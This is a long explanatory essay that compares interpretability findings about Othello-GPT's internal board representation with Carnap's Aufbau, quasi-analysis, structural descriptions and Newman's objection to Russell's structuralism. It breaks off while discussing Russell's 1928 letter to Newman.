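# Do AI models rebuild the world's objects from sensory similarity or from structure alone?

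## What is being asked when we ask how a model represents an object?

A neural network is a computing system that learns from examples to turn one set of numbers into another. Engineers call the numbers it computes along the way its internal representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes this as a loose sense of the word, covering more or less any internal encoding that helps a model do its work. Philosophers use the word more strictly, and ask what makes an internal state stand for a dog or a city when it is only a list of numbers. The two senses have become hard to keep apart because researchers can now read some of the lists of numbers inside trained networks as maps, timelines and game boards.

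The best-known case is a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network only on lists of legal moves, each written as a label for one of 60 squares. The network received no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which squares are adjacent. Yet the researchers could read from its internal numbers whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc, with an error rate below 2%.

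Two accounts could explain how the network came to represent the board. In the first, the network builds objects from similarities among its inputs. Moves that occur in similar circumstances come to have similar internal numbers, and a square is what a group of such inputs has in common. In the second, an object is defined by its place in a system of relations, so a square is defined only by its pattern of following, flanking and flipping relations to the other squares. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used both ideas in a 1928 book, where he tried to build every object of science from remembered similarity between experiences and to describe each object by its position in a system of relations. The two accounts overlap, since similarity is itself a relation, but they require different starting points. The similarity account needs one particular relation, given along with the input, while in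 the purely structural account the pattern is enough, whatever the relations are.

### From tokens to points in a space

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In next-token training, the network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, so that it would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a trained model might assign its highest probability to "be". Othello-GPT was trained the same way, but on move labels instead of words and whole games instead of sentences.

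Most language models, including Othello-GPT, are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" can gain information about the class. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each activation has 512 numbers.

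We can treat an activation of 512 numbers as a point in a space of 512 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. The distance between points x and y is calculated as it is on paper: √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₅₁₂ − y₅₁₂)²). These distances often make sense to a human reader. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives an illustration in which the points for "country", "town" and "city" lie near one another, and some way from a second cluster of "income", "payment" and "costs".

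To find out what an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a simple predictor that uses the activation to estimate some property, such as the colour of the disc on square E6. They then run a held-out test, which scores the probe on examples not used to train it. For a property with a few possible values, the score is an error rate. For a quantity such as latitude, it is usually R², which equals 1 minus the probe's summed squared errors divided by the summed squared errors of always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Scores should be compared with a baseline, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input. For Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues report that their best probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on an untrained one.

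A probe only reads activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation partway through the computation and observe the effect on the output. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Researchers can also transplant activations from one run to another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes storing activations from "The capital of France is" and inserting some of them while the model processes the same sentence about Germany. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, the inserted activations help to produce the answer.

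### Structure, with four tram stops

A tram line has four stops, Harbour, Market, Museum and Park, in that order. We can describe it with a single relation, "is one stop away from", which links Harbour with Market, Market with Museum, and Museum with Park. If we remove the names and the meaning of the relation, four things linked in a chain remain. The structure of the domain is this pattern of relations, without any account of what the things or the relations are.

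Suppose a language model produces one activation for each stop's name, giving four points p, q, r and s. Suppose also that p is close to q, q to r, and r to s, and that no other pair is close. Matching p to Harbour, q to Market, r to Museum and s to Park is then an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one matching of two domains that preserves the chosen relations. Closeness in a 512-dimensional space is nothing like a stretch of track, but an isomorphism preserves only the pattern of relations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) use the term in this sense in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* when they ask whether seven language models trained on Othello moves recover the board's layout "up to isomorphism".

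The tram line allows a second isomorphism, which matches p to Park, q to Museum, r to Market and s to Harbour and preserves every link. This is possible because the line has a symmetry, a rearrangement of a domain's members that leaves all its relations unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the pattern alone which end is the harbour.

In a real network, however, the word "Harbour" produces a slightly different activation in every sentence, so a matching has to send many points to one stop. A looser matching that still preserves the relations is called a structural correspondence. Williams traces the worry about how easy these are to find to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman objected that any collection with enough members has some relation with the structure one is looking for.

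### What a model receives in place of sensations

The term "sensory similarity" fits vision models best. A standard test image of a handwritten digit is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values, so the network receives 784 numbers that a camera or scanner produced from ink on paper. Anyone can compare two such images number by number before any training. This comparison is crude, because shifting a digit slightly to the left changes many pixels, and part of what a vision network learns is a better way to compare images. Landau and Keren describe early layers that respond to edges and later ones that respond to parts of objects.

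A text model starts with less, because its tokens are entries in a list whose numbering doesn't place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "carburettor". The closest thing it has to sensory similarity is similarity of context, where two words are alike if they tend to appear near the same other words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of social structures and geography, even without a neural network. But similarity of context is itself a fact about relations among tokens. For text models, the explanations from sensory similarity and from structure alone therefore start from the same data, and a well-formed internal map isn't enough to tell them apart.

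Othello-GPT receives each move as an arbitrary label. Square A4 is word number 4 and H6 is word number 58, and the network starts with a random list of numbers for each. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested how much the labels matter by training one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with shuffled labels. They compared the directions in activation space that probes use to read the two boards. At first the two sets looked unrelated. After they rotated one set to fit the other, the agreement reached 0.98, where 1 means identical, while random directions fitted in the same way reached about 0.68. So the internal board does not depend on the names of the moves. It may still depend on similarity of context, because shuffling the labels does not change which moves occur in which circumstances.

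### What people mean by "world model"

Researchers often describe findings like these by saying that a network has a world model. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts his 1943 suggestion that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it before taking them. The term has no agreed definition, and Melanie Mitchell (2025) quotes several that differ in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. One requires internal representations that simulate parts of the outside world, and another requires representations that keep as much of the environment's causal structure as the task needs. Mitchell also describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, illustrated with the solar system. A look-up table stores fixed answers. A map shows which planet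 is nearest the sun, an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a simulator can compute what would happen if the sun were heavier.

Work on the insides of networks mostly uses a definition near the map end of that scale. Chawla and colleagues call a world model an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process generated the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn this into an equation. Let w be a state of the world, here an Othello game in progress. Let α be the process that turns it into data, here writing down the moves, and let f₁ be the network's computation up to some layer. Let g be a simple function such as a probe, and φ the description of the world that interests us, here the layout of discs. The network contains a world model if, at least approximately,

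g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In other words, reading the activation gives the same answer as looking at the board. Both g and φ have to be simple, since otherwise g could compute the answer itself. The definition concerns a model's internals rather than its performance. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would rather not say that it has a model of the game.

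They also call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function could read the same description straight from the input data, and "emergent" if none could read it from the output. It is "causal" if its state also predicts some aspect of what the network goes on to produce. Their example is a network that an earlier team trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when that team held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

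Researchers in other fields use stricter or different criteria for a world model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires an internal state that goes beyond the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) asks whether it improves task performance. *Beyond World Models* (2025) reports that video generators and 3D scene models are also called world models. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

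### Present, used, about

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that the activations contain the information, that the model uses it, and that the activations are about the object.

A probe's success on held-out examples supports only the claim that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Similarly, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a possible network in which one part of an activation holds a perfect world model, but the later layers use only the other part.

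Evidence that a model uses a representation comes from interventions. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and then asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects the output, but the setting was too extreme to show how much the pattern contributes at ordinary strength.

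It is harder to say whether the pattern is about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz observe that any network that compresses text well will contain something that correlates with mentions of the bridge, and that such a correlate, however specific, might not be about the bridge in the way that a person's concept is. To decide whether a state represents something, many philosophers ask whether it can be wrong. Suppose a state in some system responds to dogs, and in poor light to horses too. If it stands for dogs, responding to a horse is a mistake. If it stands for whatever triggers it, it can never be mistaken, and it is hard to see what it would mean to call it a representation.

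Millière and Buckner propose a partial test for misrepresentation in their 2026 survey. When a model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activation, then shift the activation to "singular" and see whether the verb comes out right. Success would suggest that the model had misrepresented the subject, but only if we already have reason to think the activation is supposed to track grammatical number. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the capacity for error out of its criteria for representation, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's success or failure on its own. If a probe reads "white" for square E6 from an activation in Othello-GPT while the disc there is black, and the model then makes an illegal move, everyone can agree on what caused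 the move. But calling the reading a mistake also requires a reason to think the activation is supposed to track the board.

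## How did Carnap build objects from remembered similarity?

In *The Logical Structure of the World*, usually called the *Aufbau* after its German title, Carnap (1928) tried to define all the concepts of science from a few basic ones. Each definition uses only the basic concepts and those already defined. If the definitions work, we can translate a statement about planets or governments, step by step, into a very long statement containing only the basic concepts. Carnap used the new logic of Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, which has rules for defining classes and relations and had already been used to define the numbers.

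Carnap called his definitions a "rational reconstruction", a tidied version of what people do half-consciously, ordered so that each kind of knowledge comes after the kinds it depends on. He did not claim that anyone learns about the world by following them. We find out about a society's religion from what its members do and write, about another person's feelings from their face and voice, and about physical things from our own experience, so Carnap's main system starts with one person's experiences. He also sketched systems that start from physical particles or points of space-time, and considered them legitimate for other purposes.

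### Whole moments and one relation

Earlier empiricists such as Ernst Mach started from simple sensations, such as a speck of red at one spot in the visual field. Carnap thought that such sensations were already the product of analysis, and he cited Gestalt psychology, which held that people perceive wholes before parts. His basic elements are "elementary experiences", each containing everything a person is conscious of at one moment, including sights, sounds, smells and moods. Within his system these experiences have no parts, both because of the psychology and because his definitions can group elements into classes, and classes into classes of classes, but cannot divide an element.

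We can therefore describe an elementary experience only by its relations to others. Carnap uses one basic relation, recollection of similarity (Er). It holds between x and y when a person remembers x while having y and finds the two alike in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the *Aufbau* gives the example of a dark blue patch in the upper left of the visual field, followed later by a light blue patch halfway down the left side. The colours and positions are close, so the two experiences are partly alike.

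Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap's Aufbau?*, explains this likeness with distances. In his explanation, each sense has a space of possible qualities, where similar qualities are near each other. Two experiences x and y are alike in part if x contains a quality p, y contains a quality q from the same space, and the distance between p and q is at most a fixed small number ε. These spaces closely resemble the activation space of a neural network, where we can measure distances directly. Carnap, however, starts with only a list of pairs of experiences, because quality spaces are among the things he wants to construct.

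Er has a direction, because x comes before y. Carnap then drops the direction and counts every experience as similar to itself, which gives an ordinary similarity relation, written x ~ y.

### Getting qualities out of a list of resemblances

Carnap treats experiences as having no parts, so redness can't be something that many of them contain, though it seems to be. He derives qualities from nothing but a list of which experiences resemble each other, a procedure he calls quasi-analysis. His example is the piano chord c-e-g, which we hear as a single sound. Carnap thinks that a listener who had never heard another chord would hardly notice three parts in it. A trained listener notices three because the chord resembles some chords through c, some through e and some through g. So Carnap identifies the note c with the class of chords that resemble each other in the first of these ways.

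This example of the procedure uses five experiences, each containing up to three of the colours red (r), green (g) and blue (b). Two experiences resemble each other if they share a colour. We know what is in the middle column below, but the procedure may use only the last column.

| Experience | Colours (hidden) | Other experiences it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 2 |
| 2 | r, g | 1, 3, 4 |
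| 3 | g | 2, 4 |
| 4 | g, b | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | b | 4 |

Carnap looks for what he calls similarity circles. A class T of experiences is a similarity circle if

(i) x ~ y for every x and y in T, and

(ii) for every z outside T, there is some x in T that z does not resemble.

All the members of a circle resemble one another, and nothing outside it resembles them all. Experiences 1 and 2 form a circle, because no other experience resembles both. Experiences 2, 3 and 4 form another, because 1 does not resemble 3 and 5 does not resemble 2. The only other circle consists of 4 and 5. The circles {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5} contain exactly the experiences with red, green and blue, respectively.

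Carnap then treats each circle as a quality shared by the experiences in it. Experience 2 belongs to the first two circles, so it has two qualities, although it still has no parts. This recovers the whole distribution of colours except for their names. Carnap points out that we can't tell from the list which circle is red, so we have to label the circles arbitrarily.

The construction is mechanical enough for a computer to carry out. Carnap restated some of his definitions as operations for an imagined constructor to perform. Leitgeb quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour's remark that Carnap "wrote the first artificial intelligence program".

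The real system needs one more step, because Er records approximate likeness, not identical colour. Suppose that each experience contains one shade from a scale of five greys, and that two experiences are similar if their shades are at most two steps apart. Each similarity circle then covers three shades: 1 to 3, 2 to 4 or 3 to 5. We can use the overlaps between circles to separate the shades. Experiences of shade 3 belong to all three circles, those of shade 2 only to the first two, and those of shade 1 only to the first. If we group the experiences that belong to exactly the same circles, we get the five shades back. Carnap calls these groups quality classes.

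### Two ways to get the wrong qualities

Quasi-analysis worked in the table because the colours were conveniently distributed. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1951 that it can fail in two ways. Carnap had already described one of them, companionship, in which one quality never occurs without another. If experience 1 is removed from the table, red never occurs without green, and the remaining circles are {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5}. Only experience 2 now contains red, and it falls within the larger green circle, so quasi-analysis doesn't identify red as a separate quality.

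Goodman called the other failure imperfect community. It occurs, for example, when three experiences have the colours {r, g}, {g, b} and {r, b}. Each pair shares a colour, so all three resemble one another and form a single circle. The procedure therefore assigns them a common quality, although no colour occurs in all three. It also fails to identify the actual colours, because each occurs in only two of the experiences, and those two do not form a circle of their own when the third resembles both.

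Adding more experiences only partly solves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* works through a case with six experiences, which amounts to adding a pure red, a pure green and a pure blue experience to Goodman's three. The procedure now finds the three true colours, but it also finds the false quality, because the three mixed experiences still resemble one another and no pure experience resembles all three mixed ones.

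The problem comes more from the list of resembling pairs than from Carnap's procedure. Suppose the three mixed experiences did share a fourth quality x, so that they were {r, g, x}, {g, b, x} and {r, b, x}. The same pairs would still resemble each other, so no procedure that works from the list alone could find x in this case and leave it out in Goodman's. The companionship problem is similar, because once experience 1 is lost, nobody could tell from the resemblances that experience 2 contains anything more than experience 3 does.

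Carnap replied that such cases are exceptional. He argued that companionship becomes less likely as the number of things grows and as the average number of colours in each falls, and that a person unlucky enough to have the wrong sort of experiences would also go wrong in real life. Pincock (2009), in *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*, takes this to mean that the fault would lie in the person's knowledge, not in the system that reconstructs it. The strength of this reply depends on whether Carnap meant to reconstruct our knowledge or to justify it. The reply also fits poorly with his choice of basic elements, because it requires each element to have few qualities, and a whole moment of consciousness has a great many. In the 1961 preface to the second edition, Carnap called the restriction to a single basic concept too artificial. He said he would now start with something like Mach's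 sensations and use several relations, partly to avoid these difficulties.

### Replies from Mormann and Leitgeb

Thomas Mormann defends quasi-analysis by going back to an unpublished manuscript that Carnap finished in January 1923. As Del Sordo and Mormann (2022), in *The significance of Quasizerlegung for Carnap's Aufbau and scientific philosophy in general*, recount, Carnap presented its contents at a conference in Erlangen that March, to an audience that apparently did not see the point. The manuscript sets four conditions for a correct assignment of qualities, and the *Aufbau* mentions only the first two:

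1. Two experiences that resemble each other share at least one quality.
2. Two experiences that do not resemble each other share none.
3. Two experiences that resemble exactly the same experiences have exactly the same qualities.
4. No quality is superfluous, meaning that we could not remove it and still satisfy the other three conditions.

In *Der Logische Aufbau der Welt: Formale Gesichtspunkte*, Mormann applies these conditions to Goodman's three experiences. Each resembles all the others, so by condition 3 they must have the same qualities. The assignment that Goodman treats as correct, {r, g}, {g, b} and {r, b}, breaks this condition. The only assignment that meets all four conditions gives the three experiences a single shared quality, which is what the procedure produced. Mormann says that nearly all the published counterexamples break at least one of the conditions. Condition 4 also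 rules out the false quality in the six-experience case, because the true colours already account for every resemblance there and the extra circle is superfluous.

This answers the charge that the procedure fails by its own standards, but it does not recover the lost colours. A person whose experiences were red-and-green, green-and-blue and red-and-blue would still end up with one quality instead of three. Condition 4 can even make matters worse. If red never occurs without green, any two experiences that share red also share green, so the condition always removes red as superfluous.

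The four conditions also do not always determine a single solution. Mormann, in *Repräsentation, Struktur, Quasianalyse*, draws a pattern of resemblances with exactly two solutions. One assigns a common quality to the corners of a large upper triangle but not to those of a lower one, and the other does the reverse. He adds that most patterns of resemblance allow more than one solution. He finds this no more alarming than data that fit several theories or a territory that has several good maps. The comparison with maps comes from Goodman, who wrote that such a system's function is to map experience, not to recreate it. If Mormann is right, quasi-analysis produces a description that fits the resemblances, but we should not expect it to find the one true set of qualities behind them.

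Leitgeb takes the failures more seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved in 2007 exactly when quasi-analysis yields the intended circles. His theorems show that it works well for some relations, and they support Russell's similar method of defining instants of time as the largest possible groups of overlapping events. But they count against Carnap's use of quasi-analysis, because even a person with realistic experiences would probably run into imperfect community.

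So Leitgeb changes the starting point. As Pincock describes the new system, its basic elements are particular instances of qualities, such as the red of one pencil. One basic relation orders them in time. The other applies to sets of any size, not just pairs, and holds when all the members share some qualitative overlap. Applied to Goodman's three experiences, this second relation holds for each pair but not for all three together, a fact that a list of similar pairs leaves out. The repair works by adding information. Someone who knows which groups have something in common is already much closer to knowing the qualities than someone who knows only which pairs are alike.

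### From qualities to senses, things and other people

Once he has quality classes, Carnap defines a similarity relation between them and uses it to separate the senses. Red is similar to orange and orange to yellow, so a chain of similar qualities leads from red to yellow, and on to every other colour. No such chain leads from a colour to a musical note. Carnap therefore defines a sense as a class of qualities that such chains connect.

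Carnap now has several sense classes but no way yet to tell which one is sight. He can't point to a colour or mention eyes, because he hasn't defined either. Instead he counts each class's dimensions, which are roughly the independent ways in which its qualities can vary. A visual quality is a colour at a place in the visual field. The place can vary up-down and left-right, and the colour can vary in hue, saturation and brightness. That makes five dimensions. Carnap holds that no other human sense has five, so he can define sight as the sense class with five dimensions.

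Carnap noted in 1961 that the definition holds only for people with normal colour vision. For someone whose colours vary in only two ways, sight would have four dimensions and the definition would pick out nothing. Goodman found that every sense has dimension 0 in Carnap's system. This is because Carnap used the standard mathematical definition of dimension, which gives 0 for any space with finitely many points, and assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences. Leitgeb has since proposed a different definition of dimension that avoids the problem.

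After identifying sight, Carnap defines places in the visual field, the spatial relations between them, and colours and their similarities. He gives most of the definitions up to this point in full, but only outlines how he would construct the physical world. He starts with a purely mathematical space in which each point is a list of four numbers, one for time and three for position. He then gives twelve rules for projecting the colours a person has seen onto these points, along straight lines of sight from the person's point of view. The rules favour colours changing and moving as little as the experiences allow, and they let us fill in the colours of things nobody is looking at.

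A visual thing is then a group of neighbouring points whose colours stay fairly stable over time. One of these things, which Carnap calls "my body", is always close to the point of view, and contact with it goes together with sensations of touch. He uses it to help identify the other senses, and adds their qualities to the colours to make perceptual things that we can also feel, taste or hear. He then constructs the objects of physics by replacing these qualities with numerical quantities governed by exact laws.

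After physical things, Carnap constructs other people's experiences. He starts with the physical things that look and behave like the subject's own body, and constructs experiences for them from what they do and say. The part of each person's constructed world that corresponds to everyone else's is the "intersubjective" world, which science studies. Cultural objects, such as religions, come last.

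The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that the project breaks down at the step from colours to physical things. Carnap's earlier definitions let us replace a word with other words, but the twelve rules only have us choose whichever assignment of colours makes the world as a whole most sluggish, and the best choice can change with every new experience. So Carnap never defines what it means for a colour to *be at* a point of space-time. He came to accept much of this criticism. In his 1961 preface he gave up the claim that we can define physical things in terms of experiences, though he still thought that concepts of things connect with experience in looser ways. Leitgeb treats Goodman's problems as solvable within the spirit of the original, but he answers Quine's objection only by lowering the aim, asking for translations that preserve what a statement implies for possible experience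 but not necessarily everything that makes it true.

### A railway map without names

The definition of sight as the five-dimensional sense is an example of what Carnap calls a structural definite description, which singles out one object solely by its place in a network of relations. An ordinary description such as "the highest mountain in the Alps" also singles out one object, but it mentions the Alps, which must themselves be identified. If we describe the Alps through other places, we then have to identify those places too. Carnap holds that if the network of relations is varied enough, we can identify objects without anyone having to point at something.

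Carnap asks us to imagine a map of the railways of Europe and Asia that shows only stations, as unnamed dots, and the lines between them. The map is so distorted that shapes and distances are useless. To name the dots, we may compare it with the actual network or with a second map that has the names. We start with the biggest junctions. Suppose there are twenty where eight lines meet. For each one, we count the stations along each line to the next junction, which gives eight numbers. Two junctions will hardly ever have all eight in common. If they do, we compare their neighbouring junctions by how many lines meet at each and how many stations lie between them, and then we compare the neighbours' neighbours. Once we have named one dot, we can easily name the others.

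A structural description of a railway station succeeds only if exactly one station in the world fits it. If two stations still have the same position after we have surveyed the whole network, the description fails because it fits both. By contrast, when axioms in geometry define "point" and "line" purely by the relations between them, we ask only that the axioms be consistent.

This happens whenever the network has a symmetry that moves one station to the other's place. Any statement that mentions only connections, however long, is then true of both stations or of neither, so no structural description can single out either one. In a finite network, a station that no symmetry moves always has a structural description that fits it alone. We can write one by listing every connection in the network and marking the station's position in the list.

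We can reverse the tram line of Harbour, Market, Museum and Park without changing its pattern of connections, so no stop has a description that fits it alone. Suppose we add a stop called Zoo, connected only to Market. Market, Museum and Park now each have a unique description: Market is the only stop with three neighbours, Museum is the only one with two, and Park is the dead end next to Museum. Harbour and Zoo still don't, because both are dead ends next to Market and swapping them leaves the pattern the same. A symmetry may therefore leave some of a domain's objects identifiable and others not.

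Carnap breaks such ties by adding relations. If a bus runs between Zoo and Museum, Zoo differs from Harbour in being on a bus route. For his own stations he suggests adding roads, telephone lines, trade, climate and finally history. To keep the description purely structural, he cannot name these relations and can only give a diagram of each. He has to assume that anyone who inspects the geographical facts can tell which diagram shows the roads and which the telephone lines. If two places still matched after he had used every relation known to science, he would conclude that science cannot distinguish them. A person in one place could not distinguish them by saying "I am here and not there", because an identical person in the other would say the same.

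### Similarity gives the relation, structure gives the description

The five coloured experiences have a symmetry too. If we exchange 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, and leave 3 where it is, all the resemblances stay the same. The exchange turns the red circle into the blue one and the blue into the red, but leaves the green circle unchanged. So we can describe green structurally, as the quality that occurs in three experiences, but we can't distinguish red from blue by resemblance alone. Quasi-analysis can therefore find all the qualities in a domain without giving us a way to identify each one.

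The direction of Er could break this tie by identifying red as the quality that a person met earlier, if the red experiences came first. But that order is an accident of one person's history, and Carnap wanted definitions that would hold for anyone with normal senses. Defining sight by its five dimensions meets this demand.

Carnap therefore uses both similarity and structure in the *Aufbau*. He starts from the relation of remembered similarity and describes what he builds from it by its structure. His definition of sight as the sense with five dimensions expands into a long formula whose only non-logical symbol is Er, which stands for remembered similarity. We need Er to construct the qualities whose dimensions we count, and we need the structural description to tell which of the several sense classes is sight. Carnap still tried to remove Er by using what he called founded relations, which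 are experienceable or natural relations rather than arbitrary lists of pairs.

Carnap emphasised structure because he wanted knowledge that different people could share. In his view, it makes no sense to ask whether one person's sensation of red is like another's. But two people's colour sensations can still have the same pattern of similarities, with the same number of dimensions, and they can communicate this pattern. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had said that only the relations between sensations are objective. Carnap went further. He thought that a relation such as similarity also has a felt character that nobody can convey to anyone else, so science could deal only with the structure of the relations.

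Quine and Goodman read the book as an attempt to reduce science to sense experience, but since 1987 Michael Friedman and others have read it mainly as an account of how knowledge can be objective. Feest notes that Carnap's choice of a similarity relation can look contradictory on the second reading, because his structural descriptions were supposed to do without anything intuitive. The tension is real, but it arises because Carnap wanted to start from one person's experience and reach knowledge that everyone can share. He needed the similarity relation to begin the construction and structural descriptions to make its results shareable.

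Both explanations of a trained network's internal objects may therefore be partly right. The network could build its objects from some relation of similarity, perhaps similarity of word use in a language model, and we could then identify each object by its position in the resulting pattern.

### Neither realism nor idealism

Carnap's *Aufbau* is structuralist but not realist, so "structural realist" is not quite the right label for him. Structural realism is a view in the philosophy of science that John Worrall revived in 1989. It holds roughly that our best theories are right about the structure of a world that exists independently of us, even when they are wrong about what the world is made of. Leitgeb points out that this view faces some of the same difficulties that Carnap did.

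Carnap held that his starting point was neutral. Before the construction begins, the elementary experiences are neither mental nor physical, and they are not mine, because the system does not yet contain a self or anyone else. We can call them "mental" and "my own" only after we have constructed physical things and other people. Carnap compared this to arithmetic, where calling 1, 2, 3 and so on "positive" means nothing until we construct the negative numbers.

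Carnap's system can still distinguish the real from the unreal. A tram I see differs from a tram I dream of because the tram I see corresponds to an object with a place in the constructed physical world. Carnap rejected the further question of whether that whole world exists independently of minds. The *Aufbau* only kept this question out of science, but in "Pseudoproblems in Philosophy", an essay published at about the same time, he argued that neither the realist's claim nor the idealist's denial has any factual content.

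Del Sordo and Mormann connect this attitude with neutral monism, the doctrine of Mach, William James and, for a time, Russell that the world consists of elements that are in themselves neither mental nor physical. They stress that Carnap's method starts with a single domain and finds order in it, rather than starting with a mind and separate things and asking how the mind can represent them. This limits what we can borrow from Carnap when we study a neural network. Researchers who say that Othello-GPT has a world model are comparing two domains, the network's activations and a board outside the network. Quasi-analysis and structural descriptions can be applied within either domain, but the *Aufbau* has no theory of what makes one domain represent another, since for Carnap there was ultimately only one domain of objects.

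## What does Newman's objection prove, and what escapes it?

Carnap built everything within one domain of objects. Bertrand Russell, whose logic Carnap used, started with two, our perceptions and the physical events that cause them. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) argued that perceptions let us learn only the structure of those events. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, showed that if this were so, we would know almost nothing about the physical world except how many things it contains.

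### Russell's claim that we know only structure

Russell assumed that if two perceptions differ, their physical causes differ too, so someone who hears notes of different pitches must be receiving different stimuli. We can't infer what the stimuli are like in themselves, but we can infer that they form a series ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. Similarly, when we reason about light, we may use the difference between blue and red, but not the blueness of blue. Newman compared this kind of knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

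Russell used "structure" to mean what two systems share when they are isomorphic, as a gramophone record and its music are. He saw that perception rarely allows such an exact match, because different causes can produce the same perception. A man half a mile away, for example, looks the same whether or not he is frowning. Russell called systems that match many-to-one in this way "semi-similar", and they are an early case of what later writers call a structural correspondence.

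Russell also explained how to state a purely structural fact. The relation "before" is transitive, which means that if x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z. We know what "before" means from experience, but if we replace the word with a variable R, "R is transitive" uses only logic. Relations with the same structure share all the properties we can state this way, and he thought physics could tell us only about these properties.

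### Any four things stand in some order

Russell thanks Newman in the book's preface for help with parts of it. To explain structure, Newman described a map of who knows whom, where each dot is a person and each line joins two acquaintances. The people have this structure only with respect to acquaintance. They have a different structure with respect to height, and a collection of people considered without any relation has no structure.

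So a claim about structure needs a relation. But if we know only the structure of the physical world, we can't specify the relation, because then we would know something else about the world. Newman argued that Russell could make only claims of this form:

There is some relation R such that the physical world has structure W with respect to R.

This is true of any collection with the right number of members. We prove it by copying the structure from one set to another. Suppose the members of a set D have structure W with respect to a relation R, and let X be any set of the same size.

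1. Match the members of D with the members of X one to one, in any way at all. Write φ(a) for the member of X that corresponds to a.
2. Define a relation S on X as the set of pairs (φ(a), φ(b)) for which a has the relation R to b.
3. Then a has R to b exactly when φ(a) has S to φ(b). The matching is an isomorphism, so X has structure W with respect to S.

S must exist, because logicians count any set of pairs as a relation. The proof depends only on the size of X. If X is larger than D, the same steps produce a copy of the structure inside X.

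Suppose someone tells us that a key, a coin, a stamp and a pen stand in some linear order. Any four things can be put in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 linear orders, and each order is a relation, even if it is only a list of pairs such as (key, coin) and (coin, stamp). So we have learned nothing about these four things that isn't true of every four things.

A structure with a symmetry has fewer copies. Reversing the chain of tram stops leaves its links unchanged, so we can arrange four things in such a chain in only 24 ÷ 2 = 12 ways. In general, a structure with n members has n!/s copies on a set of size n, where s is the number of symmetries of the structure, counting the trivial one that moves nothing. There is always at least one copy, and Newman's objection requires only one.

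The claim that some relation exists still tells us the number of things, since we can't copy an infinite structure onto a finite set. But we expect to discover much more. Newman's example is whether matter consists of atoms. He compares matter to the London Underground, which we can describe with a plan of each station and a map that shows each station as a dot. Matter consists of atoms if its structure divides into groups in a similar way. Physicists settled the question with evidence, but on Russell's theory they would hardly have needed any, because any large enough collection has some relation that divides it in this way.

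### Russell's letter to Newman

Russell conceded the point in a letter dated 24 April 1928. *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, the 1985 paper by Demopoulos and Friedman that revived interest in the objection, quotes the letter at length. Russell wrote that his statements were "either false or trivial", as Newman had made obvious, and that he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed this himself. He added that he had not really meant that we know only structure. He had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that we can perceive such overlap.

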